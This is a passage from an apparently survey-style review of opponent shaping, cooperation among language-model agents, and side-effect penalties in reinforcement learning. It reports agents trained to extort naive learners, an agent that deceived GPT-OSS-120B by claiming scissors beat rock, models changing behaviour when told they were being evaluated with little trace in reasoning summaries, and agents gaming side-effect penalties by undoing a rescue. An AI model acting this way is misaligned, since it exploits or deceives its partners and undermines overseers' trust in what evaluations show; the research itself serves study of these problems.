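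Foerster and colleagues had left open whether a method that searches more widely than gradient methods could exploit LOLA. M-FOS did exploit it, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when trained with a genetic algorithm. When M-FOS was trained with PPO, the two scored almost the same, with −1.03 for M-FOS and −1.02 for LOLA.

Two M-FOS agents that train only against each other are in effect naive learners in the meta-game, and their final policies depend heavily on their initial ones. Lu and colleagues therefore trained them against naive learners first and gradually replaced these with the other M-FOS agent. The pair learned to play close to tit-for-tat, each scoring −1.01. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise reports that M-FOS agents commonly learn to exploit when trained against naive learners and learn to reciprocate when trained together.

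When a game is too large for a policy to be written as five numbers, M-FOS uses two networks, one to summarise the last episode and one to play. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) replaced them with a single network in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Their agent, Shaper, keeps its memory between episodes and clears it only when a new partner arrives. They trained it with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and move towards those that raise the total return.

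Shaper got −0.1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, while its naive partner got −2.8. In another test, the partner stopped learning after two episodes, so Shaper could no longer influence its learning. Shaper detected this, switched to exploiting the partner's fixed policy, and got −0.8 per round. A version without memory between episodes got −1.25.

The results were less one-sided in "IPD in the Matrix", where players walk around a grid collecting Cooperate and Defect coins. When they meet, the mix of coins each player holds sets its probability of cooperating. Two naive learners got 5.56 each per episode, while Shaper got 22.44 and its naive partner 21.49. Shaper influenced its partner partly by limiting what the partner could try. It picked up most of the Defect coins early on, so the partner mostly held Cooperate coins, got some reward with them, and kept collecting them.

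Khan and colleagues also found that Coins is a poor test of shaping. An experienced agent could stop a beginner from learning by reaching every coin first, as Zhou and colleagues saw with M-FOS. Changing what the players see fixed this, but an agent with no memory still did as well as Shaper, scoring 5.44 to Shaper's 4.63. An agent can often tell from the current board what a player has just done. For instance, two players on the same square as a coin almost certainly went for the same coin a moment earlier.

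Learning this way takes a lot of experience. When Lee and colleagues retrained M-FOS for the prisoner's dilemma, they used 1,024 updates with 4,096 sequences in each, or about 4.2 million partners learning from scratch. Shaper needed 10 million. A simulation can supply that many, but nobody can restart a rival's agent millions of times. In practice, an agent would have to train on stand-ins for the rival, and its success would depend on the rival learning the way they do.

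### Crediting an action with what the partner learns from it

Evolution strategies use only the total return of a long sequence, which reveals little about which actions helped. Meulemans and colleagues derived a policy gradient for the meta-game, called COALA-PG, that assigns credit to single actions. The difficulty is that a learner usually plays many copies of a game in parallel and averages what it learns from them. With $B$ copies, the gradient is the expected value of

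$$\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l}\nabla\log\pi(a^b_l\mid h^b_l)\left(\frac1B\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{this episode}} r^b_k+\frac1B\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\ \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{later episodes}} r^{b'}_k\right)$$

where $a^b_l$ is the agent's action at step $l$ of copy $b$, $h^b_l$ is everything it has seen in that copy, including earlier episodes, and the rewards $r$ are those that come after the action. For the rest of the current episode, only rewards in the same copy count. For later episodes, rewards in every copy count, because the partner's updated policy plays in all of them.

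Suppose there are 16 copies, and in one of them the agent takes an action that helps its partner but lowers its own reward by 1. If the partner learned from this copy alone, its changed behaviour would later bring the agent 4. Because the partner averages over all 16 copies, its behaviour changes only a sixteenth as much, which brings the agent 0.25 in each copy. An agent that looks only at its own copy sees a loss of 1 and a gain of 0.25, so it learns not to help. But the agent gains 0.25 in all 16 copies, so the total gain is still 4. COALA-PG divides both the loss and the total gain by 16, so it credits the action with a net gain of 3/16.

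The outer sum matters for a similar reason. If the agent helps in all 16 copies, their contributions of 3/16 each add up to 3, and the total would be the same for any number of copies. Averaging them would give 3/16, and the signal would shrink toward zero as the partner's batches grew. M-FOS's rule, which Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed from its published code, averages the later rewards over the copies but doesn't divide the current ones by $B$. In this example, a loss of 1 is set against a gain of only 0.25, so the rule undervalues shaping by a factor of 16.

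The rules were tested in a prisoner's dilemma with 2 added to each of the usual payoffs, so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. Each sequence had 20 episodes of ten rounds, played in 16 copies. Over five runs, COALA-PG agents first led naive learners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end of the sequence. Agents that used the M-FOS rule with the same network defected from the start and earned less.

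Four learning-aware agents then trained together, with naive learners as partners 75% of the time. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other, while agents using the M-FOS rule defected. When a COALA-PG agent trained with an M-FOS agent and naive learners, the two learning-aware agents cooperated and got about 0.85 each.

The larger test was CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a grid of 20 squares. Each patch of dirt in the river lowers the chance of a new apple, which reaches zero at three patches. A player can also zap the other, which freezes it for five steps. Naive learners paired with COALA-PG agents zapped less and cleaned more than the COALA-PG agents. They were still better off than naive learners paired with agents trained by the other methods, because there were more apples. COALA-PG agents that had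 trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly and rarely zapped each other. However, the naive learners in that group started as copies of trained agents, because learning the game from scratch would have taken too many episodes.

### Why extortioners come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues also explain why self-interested agents that learn to exploit naive learners end up cooperating with each other. They start with the best way to treat a naive learner.

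Suppose again that an agent cooperates with probability $x$ after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. In a long game without discounting, the partner gains by cooperating whenever $x$ is above one half. If the partner is a naive learner that has learned to always cooperate, the agent gets $2-x$ per round and the learner gets $2x-1$. At $x=1$ the agent is playing tit-for-tat and both get 1. At $x=0.6$ the agent gets 1.4 and the learner gets 0.2, but the learner would still get less by defecting, which makes this extortion. A lower $x$ gives the agent a larger share but weakens the learner's reason to cooperate and slows its learning, so the agent does best with $x$ somewhat above one half.

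William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of such strategies in 2012, known as *zero-determinant* extortion. The agent with $x=0.6$ belongs to this family because its payoff is seven times its partner's, however often the partner cooperates. COALA-style training against naive learners produced policies close to this family, while random policies were not close to it. Lu and colleagues had earlier found a similar strategy by training M-FOS against a partner that always played its best response.

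When two extortioners with $x=0.6$ meet, each returns only some of the other's cooperation, so cooperation dies out and both end up with 0. But each can gain by raising its own rate of cooperation, because cooperating once more gives up 1 and brings back 1.2 through the other's response. As each cooperates more, cooperating becomes more rewarding for the other. Neither needs foresight for this. In the version of the game where Meulemans and colleagues could calculate returns exactly, learning-aware agents that faced each other just followed the gradient of their own return, and their extortion turned into cooperation.

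This account depends on naive learners. In groups of only learning-aware agents, everyone defected, because no agent could see how its behaviour changed what another learned. When the group includes naive learners, an agent that always defects can do better by starting to reward cooperation, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Agents that started out defecting almost all the time learned to cooperate. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in such a group either, since an agent can shape naive learners faster by departing from it. The policies that replaced it still cooperated fully with each other. The researchers think LOLA works for the same reason when it looks a few updates ahead. LOLA agents that looked 20 updates ahead tried to extort each other and did badly.

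The theory is convincing for the prisoner's dilemma, but the experiments with sampled play need repeating. Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG from its description because its code isn't public. Their version extorted naive learners and learned to do so faster than the original. It did not reproduce cooperation in mixed groups, scoring 0.035 against a pass mark they had set at 0.5. The reconstruction may be at fault, but cooperation in mixed groups is the most important result for the claim that learning-aware agents cooperate.

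### Learning about a partner within one game

The meta-game needs two kinds of agent, naive learners that update often and learning-aware agents that update rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that one agent can fill both roles. Their agents use *sequence models*, networks that base each action on everything that has happened in the game so far. Such a network can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its parameters, which researchers call *in-context learning*. This fast adaptation can replace the naive learner's frequent updates, while parameter updates between games provide the slow learning.

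Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. Agents had to work out from play alone what kind of opponent they faced. Identifying the opponent matters because few random strategies reward cooperation. If a strategy reacted only to the agent's last move, cooperating would bring more reward than defecting only if it made the strategy's own cooperation more likely by over 50 percentage points, which is true of one in eight random pairs of probabilities.

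The researchers used two learning methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains the sequence model to predict the next observation, reward and action. To choose a move, the agent uses the model to simulate 15 rounds ahead, estimates the value $\hat Q$ of each action, and shifts its usual probabilities $p$ towards the better one:

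$$\pi(a\mid h)\propto p(a\mid h)\,e^{\beta \hat Q(h,a)}$$

Here $h$ is the game so far and $\beta$ sets the size of the shift. The model then trains on the resulting games, and the cycle repeats.

With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other over ten runs. They defected when they trained only against each other, and when the researchers told them at the start who the partner was, by giving them either the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or a signal that the partner was another learner. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on having to infer the partner's strategy. But the signal also lets an agent defect against learners without giving up anything in its games against fixed strategies, whereas an agent that doesn't know who its partner is has to try some cooperation with everyone.

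Staged experiments test the explanation more directly. The researchers first trained a PPI agent only against random strategies, and it learned to identify a new strategy and move to the best response within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort the first. Finally, they trained two agents with extortion policies against each other. Each drew the other into more cooperation within a game, and parameter updates reinforced the change until both cooperated.

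The sequence matches the theory well for PPI but less well for A2C, which matters because Weis and colleagues say that standard reinforcement learning is enough. The A2C agent in the second stage earned about 1.25 per round, against about 0.9 for PPI, but its play was irregular and may have relied on a quirk of its frozen partner. In the last stage, pairs of A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some then returned to defection. A2C agents did cooperate in the full experiment with mixed partners. Early in that training, both kinds of agent tried to extort each other at the start of a game before cooperation rose, so the proposed mechanism probably operated there too.

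Weis and colleagues call their approach a "scalable path" to cooperation, since large sequence models already learn in context and train on varied data. Their experiments offer limited support for this. The networks were small, with 128 memory units, and the game has two actions. Five numbers describe any strategy that remembers one round, so it was easy to generate a wide range of partners at random. In Cleanup, a random policy would mostly wander about, and an agent would learn little by adapting to it. Someone would have to build partners that clean, free-ride and retaliate in different ways, and the prisoner's dilemma results don't indicate how many would be needed. The staged results make the idea worth trying in larger games, but they don't show that it works there.

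### Searching for a learning rule

In all these methods, the network that plays the game also holds what the agent has learned about shaping. Lee and colleagues discovered an update rule that is separate from that network and replaces the naive learner's gradient step. After each match, a small network computes an update for each of the five situations that can arise in a repeated game with two actions. For each situation, it receives the share of rounds spent there, the agent's own probability of choosing the first action, how often the partner chose it, and the agent's average reward. It then outputs how far to raise or lower the agent's probability. Lee and colleagues searched for the network parameters that give the agent the highest return over a lifetime of 100 matches that begins with a random policy.

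The resulting rule, called DUOS, shapes naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma. By the last of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4%. To check whether the agent's final policy alone could explain this, Lee and colleagues restarted the same naive learner and had it play against that fixed policy from the first match. By the end, it cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The naive learner's cooperation therefore came from how the DUOS agent changed its policy over time, which is strong evidence of shaping. Shaping also left the naive learner worse off. It received a reward of 0.90 per round over its whole lifetime, compared with 1.15 against the fixed policy.

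Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end. However, whenever the copies trained together, the researchers credited each with the average of their rewards. This removed the dilemma between them, so the result doesn't show cooperation between self-interested learners.

The rule worked well with unfamiliar partners. The naive learner in the tournament learned faster than any DUOS had trained with, and most of the other entrants used methods that were new to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS earned less than its partner in six of eight pairings but had the highest average reward, 2.18 per round. It would still lead without the games in which it exploited the naive learner, averaging 1.93 against 1.83 for the next-best method.

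The rule learned in the prisoner's dilemma transferred only partly to new games. Lee and colleagues gave it the new payoffs and entered it without further training in Stag Hunt and in Chicken, where both players get the worst outcome if neither gives way. It came third of seven in Chicken and fifth of seven in Stag Hunt. When Shaper wasn't among the entrants, rules trained on each game earned more than the transferred rule (2.11 versus 1.81 in Chicken and 3.67 versus 3.42 in Stag Hunt). However, the rule trained on Chicken had learned to give way, and a partner trained to exploit it gained far more than one trained against the transferred rule.

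Coins has too many situations for a rule that adjusts behaviour in each one separately, so Lee and colleagues searched for a rule that could only keep an ordinary policy-gradient step at full size, shrink it or reverse it, depending on which coins the players had last picked up. The rule they found took the full step in every case, which made it a naive learner.

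## Do these methods work on agents built on language models?

The learners in these experiments were mostly small networks that started with random policies. A language model has already learned from human text, so it may cooperate, retaliate or bargain before anyone trains it to. One question is whether training can teach a language model to shape another one that is learning. Another is whether models without such training reward and punish others sensibly, and respond sensibly to incentives.

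### Teaching one small model to shape another

ShapeLLM, the method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025), adapts Shaper to language models. Language models are transformers, which lack the internal memory that Shaper kept between episodes, so ShapeLLM puts the memory in the prompt. In each round, the shaper reads the rules, the last pair of moves, and a count of each outcome so far, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The counts carry over between episodes and keep the prompt short however long the players have played.

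Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model from 2024 with about 2 billion parameters, and each answered with a single token such as "C" or "D". They played sequences of five episodes with 20 rounds each. As with Shaper, the naive learner updated after every episode and the shaper only after the whole sequence. The table shows average rewards per round after training, over five runs with a shaper:

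| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. The naive learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting, and the shaper could get more than 3.67 only if its partner got less than 1. So by the end, the naive learner would have done better by always defecting, but it kept cooperating. The shaper had cut its cooperation sharply early in training, held it steady while its partner kept cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further.

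The matching pennies result is just as lopsided. The naive learner could have averaged zero by choosing at random. The shaper wins when the two coins match, and matches on heads and on tails came up equally often, so the naive learner played both heads and tails but in a pattern the shaper could predict.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper scored between 3.95 and 3.99 whether its partner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. However, the researchers trained a new shaper for each of these partners and adjusted its training settings between experiments. An agent that met a rival's model in the real world couldn't keep restarting until it found settings that worked.

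### Was better information enough?

The researchers tested whether a shaper succeeds because it sees more than its partner does. They paired two naive learners and let one of them also see the counts for the current episode. The extra information didn't help it in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken it got 2.60 to its partner's 1.38, but this advantage came from how the two players happened to start, not from shaping. When the researchers changed the tokens that stood for the partner's moves, and with them the partner's initial habits, the better-informed player got 1.00 and its partner got 3.00. ShapeLLM still got close to 3 against this second partner.

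Having more information within an episode therefore isn't enough to produce shaping. The control doesn't show what is enough, because the better-informed player differed from the shaper in two ways. It lost its counts at the end of each episode, and it trained on the return from one episode at a time.

### Did both players gain in the cooperative games?

Shapers raised both players' rewards in two cooperative games. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten naive pairs settled on hunting hare, and naive pairs averaged 1.30 per player. With a shaper, each player got 3.96 out of a possible 4. The other game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its partner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper got 5.88 and its partner 2.86, compared with 1 for each player in naive pairs.

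In both games, though, the shaper did best when both players cooperated. With the ordinary payoffs, the same training left its partner with a tenth of what it would have received under mutual defection. Whether a naive partner benefits from ShapeLLM therefore depends on what the designer rewards the shaper for. Rewarding it for the players' combined payoff, which the researchers considered, isn't an easy fix, because in that game's equilibrium the shaper cooperates while its partner defects.

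### Training models to reciprocate

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (November 2025) aims to train agents that cooperate without letting others exploit them. The researchers first trained several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximises its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated to some extent at first but stopped during training. The models also ended up greedy in two bargaining games.

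The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent more likely to help its partner after the agent itself has done well. They estimated advantages by comparing games that shared the same random events, so any difference in return came from the agents' actions. They also had the agent play some games against older versions of itself.

In their hardest game, Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. If both ask for everything, they split the coins and average 27.5 each per round. If they are honest about their hands and leave all the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50.

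| How the agent was trained | Reward with its own kind | Reward against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both players' summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| With Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from cooperation but were much harder to exploit. They were not perfectly fair to unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1.

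The best evidence of shaping comes from a test in which the researchers froze these agents and trained new ones against them with ordinary reinforcement learning. Over eight runs, the new agents learned to cooperate because cooperating earned them more reward. The frozen agents retaliated and forgave, much like tit-for-tat, and unlike ShapeLLM they didn't need to follow their partner's learning over many episodes. The same training against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025 set to low reasoning effort, produced an agent that exploited it. This agent sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

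Advantage Alignment isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. Three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed output, though they used the same settings as the Qwen runs. The trained agent can play without seeing its partner's rewards, but training it requires access to both players' rewards.

### Rewards and punishments among models without special training

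Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (June 2025) tested whether language models would enforce cooperation without being trained to. In each of the 15 rounds of their public goods game, seven agents first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent either a reward of 1 or a penalty of 3. The researchers reshuffled the agents' labels every round so that no agent could build a relationship with another, and they didn't specify a goal in the prompts.

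| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
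| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models in the last five rows, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the others. People in an earlier experiment with the same design contributed 18.3 and gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished.

This preference could work in principle. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that contributes its 20 tokens ends up 15.4 worse off than if it had kept them. Three reward tokens from each of the other six would make up for that, and each agent has enough sanctioning tokens to give three to everyone else. Penalizing a free-rider would have the same effect with six tokens instead of 18. But the GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B agents had no free-riders, so their success doesn't show that rewards would have persuaded one to contribute.

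*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in four one-off social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. Gemini 3 Flash defected almost always, with or without reasoning, so we can't conclude that reasoning in general makes models selfish. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B also defected almost always, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The two studies' results may differ partly because of their instructions, since a model that has to infer its own goal may well infer that it should help the group.

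Tewolde and colleagues also let the models propose payments between players, vote on the proposals and then play under the winning contract. Their prisoner's dilemma has the standard payoffs with 3 added to each, so cooperation becomes the better move if a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner more than 1. Across the four games, the models captured on average 7% of the gain available from full cooperation when they had no contracts and 80% when they did. So these models could mostly design adequate incentives when the game guaranteed payment.

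The models did worse when they had to reward one another through ordinary moves. In one version, players met a new partner each round and saw its record. The models sensibly defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so they did not reward cooperation.

### When punishment lowers contributions

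In June 2026, Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared models with people in a public goods game for four players. Each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each player. In one version, a player could then spend 1 token to remove 3 from another. All the models came from the Qwen 2.5 family, which dates from 2024. The table shows average contributions in the last round:

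| Model size (parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |

The comparison with people exaggerates the gap, because most of the models had less room to increase their contributions. People's contributions had fallen to 3 tokens without punishment, while the 7-billion-parameter model was already contributing 15.56 and could add at most 4.44. Only the largest of the six models had room to match the human increase. Still, none of the six contributed more with punishment.

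Part of the reason may be that some models punished the wrong players. With the models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, players that contributed more received more punishment, which gives everyone a reason to contribute less. The 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors instead. Teo treats these patterns as provisional because they changed with model size and prompt wording. Teo's program also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read a model's punishment decision, so the models may have punished more than it recorded.

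Bin Tareaf (August 2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found something similar with 12 open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Allowing punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions didn't change. This fits the idea that these models punish too much, although models that punish heavily may differ from the rest in other ways.

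Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which a prisoner's dilemma prompt listed the two actions, Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Models also differ too much to generalise from one to the rest. In an older experiment described in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher as a result, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished too much and lost resources.

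### How much does a model care about another's reward?

The incentive calculations so far all assume that a recipient wants only its own reward. Perrault and Wilder tested this assumption in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. In their simulated environment, a model earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits per round to keep running. If its balance falls below zero, the environment shuts it down permanently. The model chooses between packages that determine which tasks it and another instance do and how many credits each receives. In one example, a model with 9 credits can either take 1 more, which is just enough to survive, or let the other instance have 100 and be shut down.

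GPT-5.6 Sol valued another instance's credits as highly as its own if the prompt called that instance its "continuation" or "fork", or said that it had similar goals. It valued other instances' credits less. It often accepted its own shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 extra credits but almost never did so for a fork, even though both prompts described a copy with the model's entire context and differed only in which of the two words they used.

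Sol also gave more weight to other instances' credits, and gave up more of its preferred tasks for them, when the prompt said that future partners would see its choices. GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other instance's credits as much as its own, and making its choices public hardly changed them. It was more willing to let another instance be shut down if that instance spent its spare credits on video games.

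Much of this changed when Perrault and Wilder told the models that they were in an evaluation that would be repeated many times and scored by the average credits a model obtained. Sol and GLM became much less generous, while Fable began to favour its own copies over other models. Perrault and Wilder expect results from any one setting to be a poor guide to behaviour in others, and the models may have been playing along with an obvious simulation. Asking a model for its reasons doesn't settle the matter, because several of the changes in Sol's behaviour barely showed up in the summaries of its reasoning.

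The weight a recipient puts on the giver's reward affects what a payment can do. Call this weight $w$, and suppose the giver pays $\eta$ out of its own reward whenever the recipient cooperates in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs the recipient 1 and brings the giver 2, so the recipient prefers to cooperate when

$$2w - 1 + (1-w)\,\eta > 0$$

A purely selfish recipient, with $w=0$, needs a payment above 1, as before. At $w=0.25$ it needs only about 0.67, and above $w=0.5$ it cooperates without payment. At $w=1$, which is roughly how Fable treated most other instances, the payment has no effect, because it only moves reward between two agents the recipient values equally. A giver that assumed $w=0$ would give such a recipient more than it needs. With a model like Sol, changing a single word in the prompt might change $w$.

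## How can an agent avoid harming others without predicting their responses?

A giver can easily give the wrong amount of reward if it misjudges how much a recipient cares about others or how fast it learns. An agent that only aims to avoid harming others needs neither estimate. It has to know how its actions affect other agents, but not how those agents will change their behaviour in response. It still needs some idea of what counts as harm. Some methods penalise any large change to the environment, some have the agent judge others' situations by its own rewards, and some give it the others' rewards.

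### Penalising unnecessary change

A reward function usually covers only the task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that minimises travel time and so speeds through puddles, splashing pedestrians. Designers can't list every such side effect in advance, but they can penalise the agent for changing its surroundings more than the task requires.

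Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'_{t+1}$ is a *baseline* state, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s_{t+1}$ departs from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Their measure, *relative reachability*, looks at every state the environment could be in and asks how many steps the agent would need to get there. The penalty is the average amount by which states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state with that vase intact, so the penalty is large. A big enough task reward can still outweigh it, which lets an agent break eggs to make an omelette.

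The choice of baseline determines whether the penalty leads an agent to protect others or harm them. The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human. The agent can reach its own goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the human has eaten, the agent can't reach any state that contains the dish, so it is penalised for a change the human caused. Agents with this baseline learned to knock the dish off the belt, while agents with no penalty mostly left it alone.

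The agent can instead compare the current state with the one that would exist if it had done nothing since the start. The human eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this comparison causes a problem when the agent's task is to take a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. The agents in this test collected their reward for rescuing the vase and then put it back on the belt.

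Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, so the agent is penalized only once for a rescue. To catch delayed effects, they compare what would happen next in each case if the agent then stayed idle.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses the same stepwise baseline but measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of changes in which states it can reach. Its method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. The agent learns Q-values for each, and the penalty for an action is the total amount by which it changes those Q-values compared with doing nothing. Random goals work because many different goals depend on the same things, and five were enough in the paper's small grid worlds. The full method passed all five of the paper's tests. As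 in the sushi problem, a version that used the starting state as its baseline intervened to stop a pallet from reaching a person.

The weight of the penalty is hard to set. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, so the agent lost the ability to pursue any of the extra goals. The penalty for losing that ability equalled the weight, so agents with a weight above 1 never finished the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

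### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects can matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They therefore reward the agent for how quickly it could complete a possible future task, averaged over all possible goal states. On its own, this reward also makes the agent take the sushi, because some future tasks might involve it.

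To prevent this, they have the agent imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far. A future task counts only once both agents could have completed it. In an environment without randomness, the agent's reward for a task is therefore the smaller of the two agents' discounted values. After the human has eaten, the imagined agent can't complete any task involving the dish, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. The researchers prove that, without randomness, no behaviour earns more of this extra reward than doing nothing.

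In the sushi test, this change reduced interference from once per episode to zero when the agent calculated the future-task reward exactly. When a neural network estimated the reward, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The network was less reliable in a harder puzzle with three boxes, where the agent still pushed about one box per episode into an unrecoverable position.

This method compares the agent with an imagined one that has been idle since the start of the episode, instead of using the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues explain why with an agent that leaves a house and must decide whether to shut the door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised when it opens the door, but one step later the open door is part of the baseline and the broken vase counts as normal, so the agent has no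 reason to shut the door. It does have a reason if it is compared with an agent that never left the house. However, neither baseline handles both cases. The idle-agent baseline presumably brings back the incentive to return the rescued vase to the belt, because without randomness the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard for comparison. The 2018 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car would not be penalized, because a crash is worse. Similarly, in the social dilemma Cleanup, an agent that never cleans the river does no damage by this standard, since the river would have been just as dirty if it had done nothing. A penalty on lost options might stop an agent from permanently stripping an orchard, but it wouldn't stop free-riding.

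*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) points out that these penalties are also limited because they depend only on what the agent itself will be able to do. An agent that walks off with the only key to a workshop keeps nearly all its own options while locking everyone else out. To notice this harm, the agent has to consider the situation from someone else's position.

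### Swapping places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, have the agent imagine itself in the other's place. Their method extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained to estimate Q-values. The agent first learns an ordinary Q-function from its own rewards. After each step, it constructs an imaginary state in which it and the other agent have swapped positions, and uses its own Q-function to estimate how good that would be. It then trains a second, "empathic" Q-function towards the target

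$$\beta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big] + (1-\beta)\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_{\text{swap}},a')$$

and chooses its actions with that second function. Here $s'$ is the state after the action, $s'_{\text{swap}}$ is the same state with the two agents swapped, and $\beta$ is the *selfishness* weight. At 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at 0 it cares only about what it takes to be the other's return.

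In the main test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. When they collide, the one above or to the right harms the other. A harmed cat leaves the room, while harm to the robot ends the episode. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps running, up to 500. It gets no reward for sparing the cat. But it has learned from its own collisions which positions are dangerous, so it expects a low value when it imagines itself in the cat's position.

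Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps. Bussmann and colleagues explain that the cat is the only danger in the room, so a robot that harms it early is safe for the rest of the episode, while a robot that spares it remains in danger. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat. An ordinary DQN with a penalty of 100 for each harmed cat also learned to avoid harm, but its designer had to think of the cat beforehand.

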